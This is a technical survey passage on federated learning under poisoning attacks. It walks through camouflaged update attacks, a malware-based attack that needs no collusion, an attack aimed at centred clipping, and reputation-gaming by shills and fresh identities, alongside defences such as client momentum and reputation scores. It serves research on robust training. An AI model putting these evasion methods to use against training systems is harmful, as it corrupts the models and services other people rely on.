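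Knowing the honest updates helps an attacker little against Krum but clearly more against the trimmed mean. Fang and colleagues also found that attacks on the trimmed mean and the median did much more harm when they pushed the model against the direction of training than when they pushed it off course in any direction. Their results are consistent with the error rates that Yin and colleagues proved, because those rates leave out constants, which can be large in practice.

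These attacks are designed for a particular aggregation rule, though they also do some harm to other rules. The min-max and min-sum attacks in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021) need no knowledge of the rule. The attackers choose a harmful direction, such as the opposite of the average honest update, and move their updates in that direction as far as one of two limits allows.

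- In the min-max attack, the false update's greatest distance to any honest update may not exceed the greatest distance between two honest updates.
- In the min-sum attack, the sum of its squared distances to all honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for an honest update.

In the seven-report example, the honest reports span 0.7, so min-max attackers who want a low result can send a value as low as 0.8. Min-sum attackers can go as low as 0.74, slightly below every honest report. In a large model with independent noise, both limits allow a shift of about one standard deviation in every coordinate. At that distance, an attacker's update is as close to the honest updates as they are to each other.

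### How many attackers a deployed system faces

In most of these experiments, attackers controlled between a fifth and a half of the clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that this share is unrealistic for systems in use, where attackers are few and the server samples a small part of the clients each round. They also argued that simple defences are enough for such systems.

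Sampling leaves few attackers in any round if they are a small share of clients. Suppose 1,000 of a million phones are compromised and the server picks 100 per round. About 90% of rounds include no attacker, and only about one in 200 includes two or more. A lone attacker who shifts every parameter by 1σ moves the average of 100 updates by 0.01σ, a tenth of the average's ordinary noise. The formula for *z* also leaves that attacker practically no room to shift the median, because half of the honest updates would have to lie beyond the attacker's own.

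Krum is an exception because it outputs a single update. In a large model with independent noise, the update from a lone attacker who stays slightly below 1σ is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum selects it whenever the server samples that attacker. The server does so in about one round in ten here, so even this attacker has little influence compared with the attackers in the experiments.

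Coordinating an attack is also difficult. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) puts the share of clients needed for a successful attack at about 20%, or 200,000 devices in a system with a million. In the attacks described so far, those devices would also have to exchange their updates every round and agree on a false one. Firewalls may detect the traffic, phones disconnect and reconnect, and defenders can stop the whole attack by finding the server that controls it.

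One reply is that attackers don't have to break into real devices, since they can run many fake clients on their own machines, just as they could open many accounts on a rating site. This works only if the federated system fails to verify its clients.

XFED removes the need for compromised phones to communicate with each other. Malware on each phone computes an honest update and then adds a fixed harmful vector, scaled to keep the result within the likely range of honest updates. The malware estimates the scale from the global models that the server sends out, so it needs neither other clients' updates nor the server's aggregation rule. Mouri and colleagues report that the attack got past eight defences on six datasets and did more harm than six earlier attacks. A server with trustworthy data of its own could reduce the damage, but the researchers object that collecting such data goes against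 the purpose of federated learning.

XFED only partly answers the objection. It defines an attack without collusion as one in which devices share no information during the attack, but it lets them use what they knew beforehand. If every copy of the malware contains the same harmful vector, its author has coordinated the attack in advance. The malware must also reach a large share of the clients. Mouri and colleagues cite Triada, Joker and Stuxnet as evidence that malware can spread quietly and interfere with selected targets, but these examples show only that the infection is plausible, not that it would reach a fifth of a system's clients.

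A federation of hospitals or companies may have only ten members, all of whom take part in every round, so a single dishonest member is 10% of the clients and sampling doesn't dilute its influence. Mouri and colleagues consider coordinated attacks unrealistic there because an outsider would have to break into several well-monitored networks, but that argument doesn't apply to a member that chooses to cheat.

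Researchers continue to test defences against large groups of attackers. The experiments in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) include the attack from *A Little Is Enough* and the reversed gradients of Xie and colleagues. In several of the paper's other attacks, 40% or 60% of the clients are Byzantine. Such tests are useful for finding an aggregation rule's weaknesses, but they don't show how much the rule would help a system with one attacker per thousand clients.

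### Raters who shade every score

A rating site faces the same attack if a group of raters gives every item slightly less than it deserves. Suppose 100 people rate many items on a scale that allows fractions. Eighty are honest, and their ratings scatter around each item's true quality with a standard deviation of one star. The other 20 are shills who rate every item exactly half a star below its true quality. This makes the average 0.1 stars too low.

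Iterative filtering makes this worse. After the first pass, the shills are only 0.4 stars from the consensus on every item, while an honest rater is typically a full star away, so the shills look like the most careful raters. With β = 1, each shill then gets more than six times the weight of an honest rater. Over the next three passes, the error in the scores grows from 0.10 to 0.31, 0.44 and 0.49 stars, and the 20 shills end up determining every score.

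With β = ½, the error stops growing at about 0.26 stars. The same holds for model updates, because this version computes the geometric median. If 20 of 100 clients shift every parameter by half a standard deviation, the geometric median of each parameter moves by about 0.26σ, compared with 0.1σ for the average. Larger shifts do not move the geometric median any further, so it is more accurate than the average when the shift is above about 1.3σ.

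Shills can choose their ratings more easily than attackers can choose their updates, because they can read the current scores on the site and subtract half a star. But many sites accept only whole stars. To rate an item half a star below a quality of 4, the shills must give it a mixture of 3s and 4s, so their ratings scatter as honest ones do. With β = 1, they then lower the scores by about 0.22 stars instead of half a star. If a server accepts updates with exact values, its attackers can all send the same update. The shift they cause also affects later training, because every honest client starts the next round from the shifted model, whereas the same shift on a rating site would lower a rating only once.

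## Momentum and clipping against attacks spread over time

Attackers can ruin the model even when an aggregation rule limits their influence in every round, because small shifts in the same direction add up. The lone attacker among 100 clients in the earlier example moved the average by 0.01σ, a tenth of its noise. With one such attacker in every round, the shifts total 0.01σ × *T* after *T* rounds, while independent noise grows only to 0.1σ × √*T*. The two are equal after 100 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the total shift is 100σ and the noise is 10σ.

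On a bowl-shaped loss, the honest gradients grow as the model drifts from the minimum, so they pull it back more strongly. If the gradient at distance *x* is μ*x* and the aggregate has a constant bias *b*, the model settles at *x* = *b*/μ. A small bias can therefore move the model a long way in a direction where the loss is almost flat, where μ is small.

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, tested whether this build-up causes the damage. They ran the attack from *A Little Is Enough* against the trimmed mean but reversed the sign of the shift every round. The shifts cancelled out and training converged normally. In the ordinary attack, the shifts in consecutive rounds had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. The direction stays consistent without extra effort from the attackers because their shift is a multiple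 of the standard deviations of the honest updates, which change slowly during training.

### Rules that don't track who sent what

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that a large class of rules cannot stop such attacks completely. Their theorem covers every rule whose output stays the same if the clients swap names within a round. It assumes that

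- a fraction δ of the *n* clients is Byzantine, and these are the same clients in every round,
- the Byzantine clients see everything the honest ones compute,
- honest gradients are independent and unbiased, with variance at most σ², and
- the number of attackers, δ*n*, is at least 4(1 + log *t*) for *t* rounds, or 32 attackers for 1,000 rounds.

For any such rule, there is a bowl-shaped loss with curvature μ on which the expected loss after *t* rounds still exceeds the minimum by an amount of order δσ²/μ.

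The proof constructs two problems that the server cannot tell apart. In an example with 600 clients, 60 possible attackers and σ = 1, every client in the first problem is honest. A client's gradient is usually μ*x*, but with probability 1/60 it is μ*x* − 7.75. The average gradient is μ*x* − 0.13, so the minimum is at 0.13/μ. In the second problem, every honest gradient is exactly μ*x* and the minimum is at 0, but about ten attackers per round subtract 7.75 from theirs. With probability at least one half, the server receives the same collection of numbers in every round of both problems, so its answer must be wrong for at least one of them.

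A server that tracked which client sent each value could distinguish the two problems, because in the first each of the 600 clients sends a low value about once every 60 rounds, while in the second the low values always come from the same 60 clients.

The theorem covers Krum, Bulyan, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. It also covers a server that remembers its past aggregates but not which client sent which update. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the limit applies to every method if the attackers can be different clients each round, and they suggest registering participants to prevent this. Zhang's simulated raters exploited the same weakness by returning under new names every day.

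The theorem shows that a bad problem exists, and ordinary training may be easier.

### Failures with no attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues also found that established rules can fail even when every client is honest. If an odd number of clients each report +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true mean is 0, but Krum and the median always output +1 or −1, no matter how many clients there are.

A more realistic case comes from handwritten digits. Each class was half as common as the one before, so the two most common classes contained 75% of the images. The images were divided among 16 clients, which computed each gradient from a single image. Gradients from the same class resemble one another, so Krum, the median and the geometric median favoured the two common classes. These rules reached at most 75% accuracy, which is what a model gets if it learns only those classes. The trimmed mean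 was not limited to 75%.

A batch of one image is an extreme choice. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that the median and Krum may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is close to normally distributed. They expect more trouble with language data and with classes of very unequal size.

### Averaging each client's gradients

Their remedy has two parts. The first is client momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients:

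*m*ₜ = (1 − β)*g*ₜ + β*m*ₜ₋₁

Here *g*ₜ is the client's new gradient and *m*ₜ₋₁ is what it sent in the previous round. With β = 0.9, the new gradient has a weight of 10%, the previous one 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on.

If the noise is independent from round to round, the variance of this average settles at

(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = (1 − β)/(1 + β)

times the variance of a single gradient. For β = 0.9 that is 5.3%, so the standard deviation falls to about 23% of its former value. For β = 0.99 it falls to about 7%.

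Averaging reduces the noise in honest updates but not a constant shift. If an attacker keeps shifting a parameter by 1σ, the attacker's averaged value is now 4.4 standard deviations from the honest mean with β = 0.9, and 14 with β = 0.99. To stay as well hidden as before, the attacker has to reduce the shift to 0.23σ or 0.07σ, respectively.

Each client stores its own momentum, so the server doesn't have to keep client records. The theorem still doesn't apply to this method, because each honest client's message depends on that client's past gradients.

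Karimireddy and colleagues prove that client momentum, combined with a suitable robust rule, brings the average squared length of the gradient down to the order of

√( (σ²/*T*) · (1/*n* + δ) )

after *T* rounds. Unlike the error in the earlier theorem, this goes to zero as training gets longer. With 100 clients and ten attackers, the second bracket is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so training needs about 11 times as many rounds to reach the same bound, leaving out constants. The proof requires 1 − β to shrink in proportion to the step size, so a longer training run uses smaller steps and a longer memory. It also assumes that all honest clients draw from the same data.

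### Centred clipping

The second part of the remedy is an aggregation rule. The server starts from its last aggregate *v*, limits each client's distance from *v* to a radius τ, and averages the results:

*v*_new = *v* + (1/*n*) Σ (*m*ᵢ − *v*) · min(1, τ/‖*m*ᵢ − *v*‖)

Suppose the last aggregate *v* was 1.0, τ is 0.5, and the server receives the same seven reports as before, with both attackers at 10. The honest reports of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 differ from *v* by −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. None of these differences exceeds τ in size, so the server leaves them unchanged, but it reduces each attacker's difference from 9 to 0.5. The seven differences then add up to 1.6, so the new aggregate is 1.0 + 1.6/7 = 1.23, compared with an honest mean of 1.12. With these honest reports, the aggregate stays between 0.94 and 1.23 whatever the attackers send.

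If the attackers send 0.9 instead, the server clips nothing and gets the plain average of 1.06. Against a camouflaged attack, centred clipping thus behaves like averaging, which did better than the filters in that case. It still limits the damage from a crude attack, and it takes about as much computation as the median.

Client momentum also lets the server use a smaller clipping radius. In the large digit network, honest updates are about 12.9 from their mean, so a radius of 13 leaves them unchanged. Ten attackers among 100 clients could then move a single parameter by up to 1.3. With momentum at β = 0.9, the distance of honest updates from their mean falls to about 3, and a radius of 3 limits the attackers' shift to 0.3.

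The result of centred clipping depends on its starting point. If *v* started at 5 in the seven-report example, each honest client could pull it down by only 0.5/7, and each attacker would pull it up by the same amount, so one pass would move it to 4.79. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026), a paper on servers that don't wait for all clients, describes centred clipping as robust if its starting point is close to the honest mean and the radius suits that distance.

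The proven guarantee is weak in practice. It holds only when the fraction of attackers, δ, is at most 10%, and it allows a squared error of up to 4,000δ times the average squared distance between two honest updates. With 10% attackers, the error could be 20 times the typical distance between honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues say they didn't try to optimise these constants.

Their experiments went well beyond 10%. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and batches of 32, with momentum β set to 0, 0.9 and 0.99. Momentum improved most rules against most attacks, and centred clipping did best in almost every test. With momentum, it performed almost as well as training without attackers, even against the attack from *A Little Is Enough* and the reversed gradients of Xie and colleagues.

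The number of attackers in these tests is unclear. The main text gives 11 for the reversed gradients and 5 for the other attacks, while the appendix gives 11 for all of them. The appendix also reports a *z* of about 1.06 for the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which matches the corrected formula's value for 11 attackers, not its value of 0.25 for 5.

Karimireddy and colleagues also tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 without momentum and found that accuracy hardly changed, which they took as a sign of stability. But a radius of 1,000 probably leaves every camouflaged update unclipped. If so, the test mostly shows again that averaging copes fairly well with such attacks.

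### An attack aimed at the centre

Centred clipping measures distance from the last aggregate, and attackers can work out what that was. They subtract the latest global model from the one before it and divide by the learning rate. Özfatura and colleagues built an attack on this, which they call relocated orthogonal perturbation. In each round, the attackers

1. mix the last aggregate with the current honest mean, giving the last aggregate a weight of 0.9,
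2. take a vector of ones and remove the part that points along this mixture, which leaves a direction at right angles to it,
3. scale that direction to length 1, and
4. add it to the last aggregate and send the result.

The false update is exactly 1 away from the centre, so a server with a radius of 1 doesn't clip it. A smaller radius shortens the attackers' push but doesn't change its direction. Momentum helps the attackers here because the aggregate changes slowly, and so does the direction at right angles to it. The shifted aggregate then becomes the centre for the next round.

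Clipping can increase the error attackers cause. Suppose 20 honest clients send updates that lie 3 away from the true value in random directions, and five attackers each send the last aggregate shifted by 1 in the same fixed direction. With plain averaging, the aggregate settles 0.25 from the true value. With a clipping radius of 1, the server shortens each honest update's difference from the last aggregate to about a third, including the part that would correct the error. The error is 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45 in the first three rounds and levels off at about 0.77. Halving the radius halves both the attackers' shift and the honest clients' correction, so the error reaches the same level more slowly.

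Özfatura and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with five attackers among 25 clients whose data were similar. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Centred clipping used a radius of 1.

| Rule | Attack | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping | *A Little Is Enough* | 36.9 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| Centred clipping | Relocated orthogonal perturbation | 22.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
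| Trimmed mean | *A Little Is Enough* | 49.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 |
| Trimmed mean | Relocated orthogonal perturbation | 60.7 | 61.9 | 65.9 |
| Geometric median | *A Little Is Enough* | 31.9 | 32.3 | 72.3 |
| Geometric median | Relocated orthogonal perturbation | 37.8 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

The results strongly support client momentum against the older attack. Most of the improvement comes from momentum rather than clipping, since the trimmed mean with β = 0.99 is within two points of centred clipping. Centred clipping is the worst of the three rules against the new attack with the same β.

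Placing the false updates near the last aggregate harms centred clipping most. With β = 0.9, its accuracy was 63.6% when the attackers added a shift to the current honest mean, and 46.2% when they added the same kind of shift to the last aggregate. For the trimmed mean, the figures were 67.0% and 64.1%. The attackers also don't need to see honest updates, since a version of the attack that used only the last aggregate reduced the accuracy of centred clipping to 40.1%.

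Momentum still gives good protection when attackers are few. With β = 0.99, centred clipping reached 85.1% accuracy with one attacker among 25 clients, 79.6% with two and 65.9% with three. Without momentum, one attacker reduced accuracy to 60.4%.

### Hiding the reference point

Özfatura and colleagues propose sequential centred clipping, a defence that makes the reference point harder to predict. The server sorts the clients by how closely their updates match the direction of the last aggregate and divides the sorted list into clusters. It then forms groups by drawing one client at random from each cluster, which tends to separate attackers who send similar updates. It averages the first group, clips that average around the last aggregate, and uses the result as the reference point for the next group. With 25 clients in groups of three, the reference point changes nine times per round.

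They report near-normal accuracy against all the tested attacks with β = 0.9, and claim "complete robustness" against relocated orthogonal perturbation in their conclusion. The evidence for that claim is limited. They designed the attack against ordinary centred clipping and did not adapt it to the new defence. They also acknowledge that several attackers can end up in one group, particularly under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. In their algorithm, a group average that lies within the radius replaces the centre completely, so the last group can determine the whole aggregate, and an attacker in that group would make a third of it false.

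### What later work found

The clipping radius is harder to choose than the first experiments suggested. Özfatura and colleagues found that training was more likely to diverge with a radius of 10 or more. With a radius of 0.1, β = 0.99 and clients with different data, training failed on CIFAR-10 even without attackers. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) reports a similar problem with a method that clips changes in momentum. In a test with 20 honest clients, that method had the lowest accuracy of all those compared. The paper attributes this to a bias that clipping introduces unless the clipping level is chosen carefully.

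Momentum cannot remove lasting differences between clients. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) bounds how far apart honest clients' averages lie. The part of the bound due to sampling noise shrinks by the factor (1 − β)/(1 + β), but the part due to differences between the clients' true gradients does not depend on β. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) warns that such differences make the clients' momentum vectors drift apart, which can break robust aggregation.

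The server can also apply momentum itself. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) found that this improved most robust rules in most cases on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The benefit was largest when the system added noise to protect users' privacy. With this noise but without server momentum, centred clipping lost more than 30 points of accuracy in some tests. The theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues still applies to a server that stores only aggregates, so server momentum can reduce the error from a persistent attack but is not guaranteed to remove it.

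Client momentum also needs clients that return often. If a server picks 100 of a million phones per round, each phone takes part about once in 10,000 rounds, and its last gradient was computed on a very different model. The method fits a federation of hospitals much better.

### Averaging a rater's history

A rating site could use the same idea by averaging how far each rater's scores lie above or below the consensus. In the earlier example, 20 shills rated every item half a star too low, and honest ratings had a standard deviation of one star. On any one item, a shill's score looks normal. In a running average over many items with β = 0.9, the honest raters' averages have a standard deviation of only 0.23 stars, so a shill's average is about 2.2 standard deviations below the honest mean. With β = 0.99, the gap is about 7 standard deviations. Iterative filtering missed these shills because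 it squares each deviation before averaging, which discards the sign.

The site would also catch honest but strict raters, and a shill could hide by overrating some items to offset underrating others. A client cannot hide this way because it keeps a separate running average for every parameter. It can bring a shifted average back to normal only by reversing the shift in the same parameter, which undoes the damage, as the test with alternating signs showed.

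An average with a long memory responds slowly to real change. If a hotel drops from 4 stars to 2 and the site publishes a running average with β = 0.9, the score falls halfway to 2 after seven new ratings and 90% of the way after 22. With β = 0.99, it takes 69 and 230. Jøsang and Ismail's beta system has the same delay when it multiplies old ratings by 0.9. Unlike a rating site, which can't control how fast a hotel declines, a server can compensate by taking smaller steps, so that the model and the true gradient change more slowly than old gradients lose weight in the clients' averages.

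## Reputation scores for clients

With client momentum, each client stores its own history. Reputation schemes instead keep a record of each client on the server, based on a test of every update. The theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues does not cover these schemes either. Some of them take their formulas almost unchanged from rating systems.

### A beta score for each client

Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, give each client a reputation *p* between 0 and 1. Every client sends back a full model, and the server

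1. averages the models, weighting each client by *p* times its number of training examples,
2. computes the cosine similarity between each client's model and that average,
3. compares the mean of these similarities with their median, and drops clients more than ξ standard deviations below the median if the mean is lower, or more than ξ above it otherwise, and
4. repeats all this with the remaining clients and a slightly larger ξ until nobody else drops out.

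ξ starts at 2 and increases by 0.5 on each pass. If seven clients have a similarity of 0.9 and three have 0.2, the mean is 0.69, the median is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.32. The limit on the first pass is therefore 0.9 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.26, and the server drops the three clients below it.

Dropping clients that are too similar to the average guards against attackers who send enormous values. These attackers dominate the average, so it points in their direction and honest clients are less similar to it. As long as honest clients are the majority, the median similarity belongs to one of them, and the attackers' similarities are above it.

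The result of this test feeds the reputation. A client starts with the distribution Beta(3, 3). After *g* updates that passed and *b* that failed, its distribution is Beta(3 + *g*, 3 + *b*), and its reputation is the mean:

*p* = (3 + *g*) / (6 + *g* + *b*)

This is the beta score for sellers, but with a stronger starting assumption than Jøsang and Ismail's Beta(1, 1). A new client scores 0.5, one with ten good updates scores 0.81, and one with five bad updates scores 0.27. Muñoz-González and colleagues call this a hidden Markov model, which suggests that a client's quality can change, but the formula only counts good and bad updates, so a failure in the first round weighs as much as one in the latest.

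The server permanently blocks a client once the distribution gives a probability above 95% that the client's quality is 0.5 or less. By the formula, this probability is 94.5% after five bad updates in a row and 96.7% after six, so the sixth triggers the block. Muñoz-González and colleagues, however, say that blocking takes at least five rounds.

The table shows the error rate, in per cent, from tests of the method with 30% bad clients, which set all their labels to zero.

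| Rule | MNIST, 10 clients | MNIST, 100 clients | CIFAR-10, 10 clients | CIFAR-10, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive averaging | 3.0 | 4.0 | 33.1 | 37.4 |
| Plain averaging | 8.5 | 90.2 | 72.8 | 80.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 79.0 | 4.6 | 58.3 | 77.5 |
| Median | 11.6 | 7.3 | 44.0 | 63.9 |

Multi-Krum's errors on CIFAR-10 were almost as high when every client was honest, so little of the error can be attributed to the attack. The comparison with the median is more informative. With 100 clients, adaptive averaging also took the server only 0.35 seconds per round, compared with 3.68 for the median and 4.51 for Multi-Krum.

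On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of spam emails, the server blocked every bad client, usually within ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, it missed most clients whose images had added noise, blocking 20% of them in the small federation and 2.7% in the large one. Missing them did no visible harm, since plain averaging performed just as well with the noisy clients.

These attacks are all fairly crude. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that subtler ones might still succeed.

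### Counting accepted parameters

Adaptive averaging assesses each client once per round, whereas the method in *Securing Federated Sensitive Topic Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (Chu, Garcia-Recuero and colleagues, 2022) assesses each of a client's parameters separately. The method is meant for a browser extension that warns people when a page about a sensitive topic, such as health or religion, contains trackers. Users correct the extension's topic labels, and federated learning keeps the pages they visited hidden from the server.

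For each parameter, the server sorts the clients' values and fits a straight line of value against rank, using a repeated median, which a minority of extreme values cannot shift far. If the values span too wide a range, the server pulls in the highest and lowest before fitting the line. Each value then gets a confidence score, which is 1 near the line and, beyond a certain distance, falls in inverse proportion to that distance. If the confidence is 0.1 or less, the server replaces the value with the median and records a rejection. Otherwise it keeps the value and records an acceptance.

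A client with *P* acceptances and *N* rejections in a round has the reputation

*R* = (κ*P* + *Wa*) / (κ*P* + η*N* + *W*)

where κ and η are the weights of an acceptance and a rejection, *a* is the reputation of a client without a record, and *W* sets how much evidence it takes to move away from *a*. The formula comes from subjective logic, which splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With κ = η = 1, *W* = 2 and *a* = ½, it becomes (*P* + 1)/(*P* + *N* + 2), the beta score for sellers. Chu and colleagues set κ to 0.3 and η to 0.7, so that a rejection counts more than twice as much as an acceptance.

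For a model with 20 parameters, if the server accepts 19 of a client's values and rejects one, then κ*P* = 5.7 and η*N* = 0.7, so the client's reputation is 6.7/8.4, or 0.80. If the server accepts ten and rejects ten, the reputation is only 4/12, or 0.33.

The server then averages each client's reputations over the current round and the ten before it, weighting each by e^(−0.5*k*), where *k* is its age in rounds. The current round gets about 40% of the total weight. If the first client in the example has always scored 0.80 and then scores 0.33 once, its reputation falls to 0.61. After three more rounds at 0.80, it recovers to 0.76.

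In the last step, the server turns reputations into weights by rescaling them so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0. Three honest clients with reputations of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 therefore get weights in the ratio 1 : 0.5 : 0, and the server ignores the third even though its reputation is almost as high as the others'. The convergence proof, which covers strongly convex losses, uses weights proportional to the original reputations, so it does not apply to the rescaled weights.

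In the main experiments, three of ten clients were malicious. They either labelled health pages as not sensitive or planted a backdoor triggered by ten frequent words. Under these attacks, the method converged 1.6 to 2.4 times faster than the other methods, with the same or better accuracy. It was also faster without an attack, reaching 82% accuracy after 24 rounds, while the trimmed mean needed 47 rounds.

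Chu and colleagues also claim an average improvement of at least 72.3% in the attack success rate, the share of attacked examples that the model classifies as the attacker wants. Elsewhere they say that the rivals' average rate was at least 72.3% higher. If the second wording is right, the method's rate was about 42% lower than the rivals', since 1/1.723 is 0.58.

With eight malicious clients out of ten, the attackers' weights fell to zero from the second round on. This is hard to explain, because a test based on medians should favor the updates of the eight attackers, and the threat model assumes an honest majority. Chu and colleagues credit the punishment of rejected updates, but this doesn't explain why the test rejected the majority's updates.

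They left out attacks that manipulate the update directly, arguing that users of a browser extension can change labels more easily than model parameters. That is reasonable for their application, but it means they did not test the method against camouflaged attacks such as the one in *A Little Is Enough*.

The seven-report example suggests that attackers can fit the line better than an honest client. If both attackers report 0.9, the sorted values are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, and the repeated median gives the line 0.6 + 0.1 × rank. One of the attackers' values lies exactly on the line and the other is 0.1 away. The honest value of 1.5 is farthest from the line, at a distance of 0.2. Attackers don't need to know their exact reputation score if they can estimate the range of honest values, which Baruch and colleagues did from the attackers' own data. This weakens Chu and colleagues'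 argument that attackers cannot plan around their reputation because only the server can compute it.

### The score inherits the test's errors

A reputation of this kind is roughly the share of a client's updates that passed the test. If the test wrongly rejects a quarter of honest updates, an honest client's reputation approaches 0.75. If it misses 80% of malicious updates, an attacker's reputation approaches 0.80. More rounds give a more precise estimate of each client's pass rate, but they don't make the test better at distinguishing honest clients from attackers.

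In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) measured such error rates for several defences in a setting where anyone may sign up to train a model for a reward. Six of their 20 clients were malicious. In one backdoor attack on a traffic-sign classifier, the AutoDFL defence, which scores updates on held-out data, caught 18% of the malicious updates and rejected 31% of the honest ones. A simple tally of its verdicts would give attackers a reputation of about 0.82 and honest clients 0.69. The server would then trust attackers more than honest clients, and its trust would become firmer with every round.

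Their own method, R2-NNM, is meant to tie reputation more closely to a strong filter. The server first replaces each update with an average of itself and its nearest neighbours. The neighbours count equally at first, but after some rounds those with a better reputation count more. Multi-Krum then selects 13 of the 20 mixed updates. A client's reputation rises if the server selects its update, and also if the update lies close to the others.

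Against two kinds of backdoor attack, R2-NNM caught 96% to 99% of malicious updates and rejected 22% to 26% of honest ones. Against direct manipulation of the update, it caught at least 99% and rejected almost no honest ones. These are good results, but the same mixing method without reputation had nearly identical rates, so they came from the filter, and the reputation scores mostly recorded which updates it had accepted or rejected.

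Bouchiha and Blanc also simulated the clients' reputation scores rather than taking them from the training runs, drawing each verdict at random with the error rates they had measured. Honest clients ended with scores of about 0.8 and attackers with less than 0.1. Bouchiha and Blanc take this as evidence that the scores reflect the quality of the defence, but the simulated scores were bound to follow the measured error rates.

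The simulation's results for one defence, DeepSight, are also a warning sign. DeepSight never rejected any client, honest or malicious, so both groups should have received the same scores, but honest clients got 0.97 and attackers 0.76. The difference must come from another part of the simulated score.

A test that measures agreement also penalises honest people who disagree. When 50 volunteers used Chu and colleagues' browser extension to label pages about COVID-19, most ended up with middling reputations because they understood "sensitive" differently. Even four privacy experts agreed only moderately with each other. The model still reached 80% accuracy on these pages, compared with 53% for an older classifier trained before the pandemic.

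### Attacks on the record

Once a server keeps records on its clients, attackers can manipulate those records as well as the model. Most of the methods are known from rating sites.

An attacker can build trust and then betray it, as the eBay sellers of the fake painting did. Under adaptive averaging, a client with 20 good updates can send 32 bad ones in a row without being blocked. The advantage is limited because the server discards every bad update it detects, whatever the sender's record. The good record helps only with updates that pass the test, which get a weight of 0.88 instead of a newcomer's 0.5. Any honest client with 20 good updates also gets 0.88.

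The short memory in the scheme of Chu and colleagues prevents a client from relying on old good behavior, but it also lets an attacker recover its reputation just as quickly. A client that attacks every tenth round has regained almost its full reputation before each attack. Chu and colleagues tested attackers who strike only once in 30 rounds and found that every method in the comparison withstood them. This is weak evidence about attackers who build up reputation for a more harmful attack, because rare attacks with flipped labels do little damage anyway.

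Bouchiha and Blanc delayed a backdoor attack until round 30 or 60 of training. The attack succeeded on less than 10% of the test examples, as it did when it began immediately, and Multi-Krum without reputation scores limited it as well as their method did. However, the share of honest clients that Multi-Krum wrongly rejected rose from 7% to 26% when the attack started at round 60, which they attribute to the attackers having more time to blend in.

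The fixed quota is a simpler explanation. Multi-Krum rejects seven of the 20 clients (35%) in every round, even when nobody is attacking. Once six attackers are among the seven rejected, it rejects only one of the 14 honest clients, or 7%. If the attack runs from round 60 to round 100, the average over all 100 rounds is 24%, close to the reported figure.

**Fresh identities.** Adaptive averaging is vulnerable to attackers who change accounts daily, as in Zhang's simulation. A blocked attacker who returns under a new name starts with a score of 0.5, which gives it 62% of the weight of an honest client with ten good updates. The server could give newcomers a lower starting score, as Jøsang and Ismail do when they ignore ratings from people with no record, but it would then learn little from honest newcomers. In a system that samples from a million phones, nearly every client in a round is a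 newcomer.

Bouchiha and Blanc carry a client's reputation over from one training task to the next, which makes new accounts even more attractive. The weight on a client's old reputation starts at zero and grows with the number of tasks it has completed, so the first tasks count most. A client with a new account can therefore earn a good score by behaving well in one task. They suggest asking participants for a deposit, which would at least make each identity cost money.

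**Copied identities.** An attacker can run many clients that all send the same or very similar updates. FoolsGold, a defence that Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh designed for this case, compares clients' updates and reduces the weight of clients whose updates are repeatedly too similar. If nine honest clients share a round with five copies of an attacker, the copies have 36% of the weight in a plain average. They would have 10% if the server gave all five together the weight of one client.

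FoolsGold thus works the opposite way from Krum, which favoured the two identical false reports in the seven-report example. De Kerchove and Van Dooren similarly proposed searching for coordinated accounts in rating systems.

The drawback is that honest clients with similar data also send similar updates, and attackers can add noise to theirs to make them less similar. In tests by Chu and colleagues, FoolsGold had not converged after 100 rounds even without an attack, although on CIFAR-10 it kept the attack success rate lower than their own method did.

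Robust and Fair Federated Learning (RFFL), which Xu and Lyu proposed in 2020, scores each client by the cosine similarity between its update and the reputation-weighted aggregate, and removes clients whose reputation falls too low. Because the aggregate includes the attackers' updates, attackers can shift it and so lower honest clients' reputations.

Suppose three honest clients send updates of equal length. Two point in the same direction, and the third is at 60 degrees to them because its data are different. With equal weights, the cosine similarity to the aggregate is 0.94 for each of the pair and 0.76 for the third client. Two attackers then join and send updates 30 degrees to the other side of the pair. The attackers' similarity is 0.88, while the third client's drops to 0.47. In the next round the server gives that client less weight, so the aggregate moves further from its update and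 its score falls again.

The attackers have made the third client the outlier without accusing anyone or sending anything extreme. The five attackers in the earlier quantile example did the same to two honest raters.

### Attackers who imitate honest clients

Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, combine several signals so that an attacker who evades one may still trip another. Their server computes three scores for each client:

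- consistency, the cosine similarity between the client's update and a moving average of its past updates,
- anomaly, which falls once the update lies too far from the round's mean, measured in standard deviations of each parameter, and
- behaviour over time, which rewards regular participation and steady response times.

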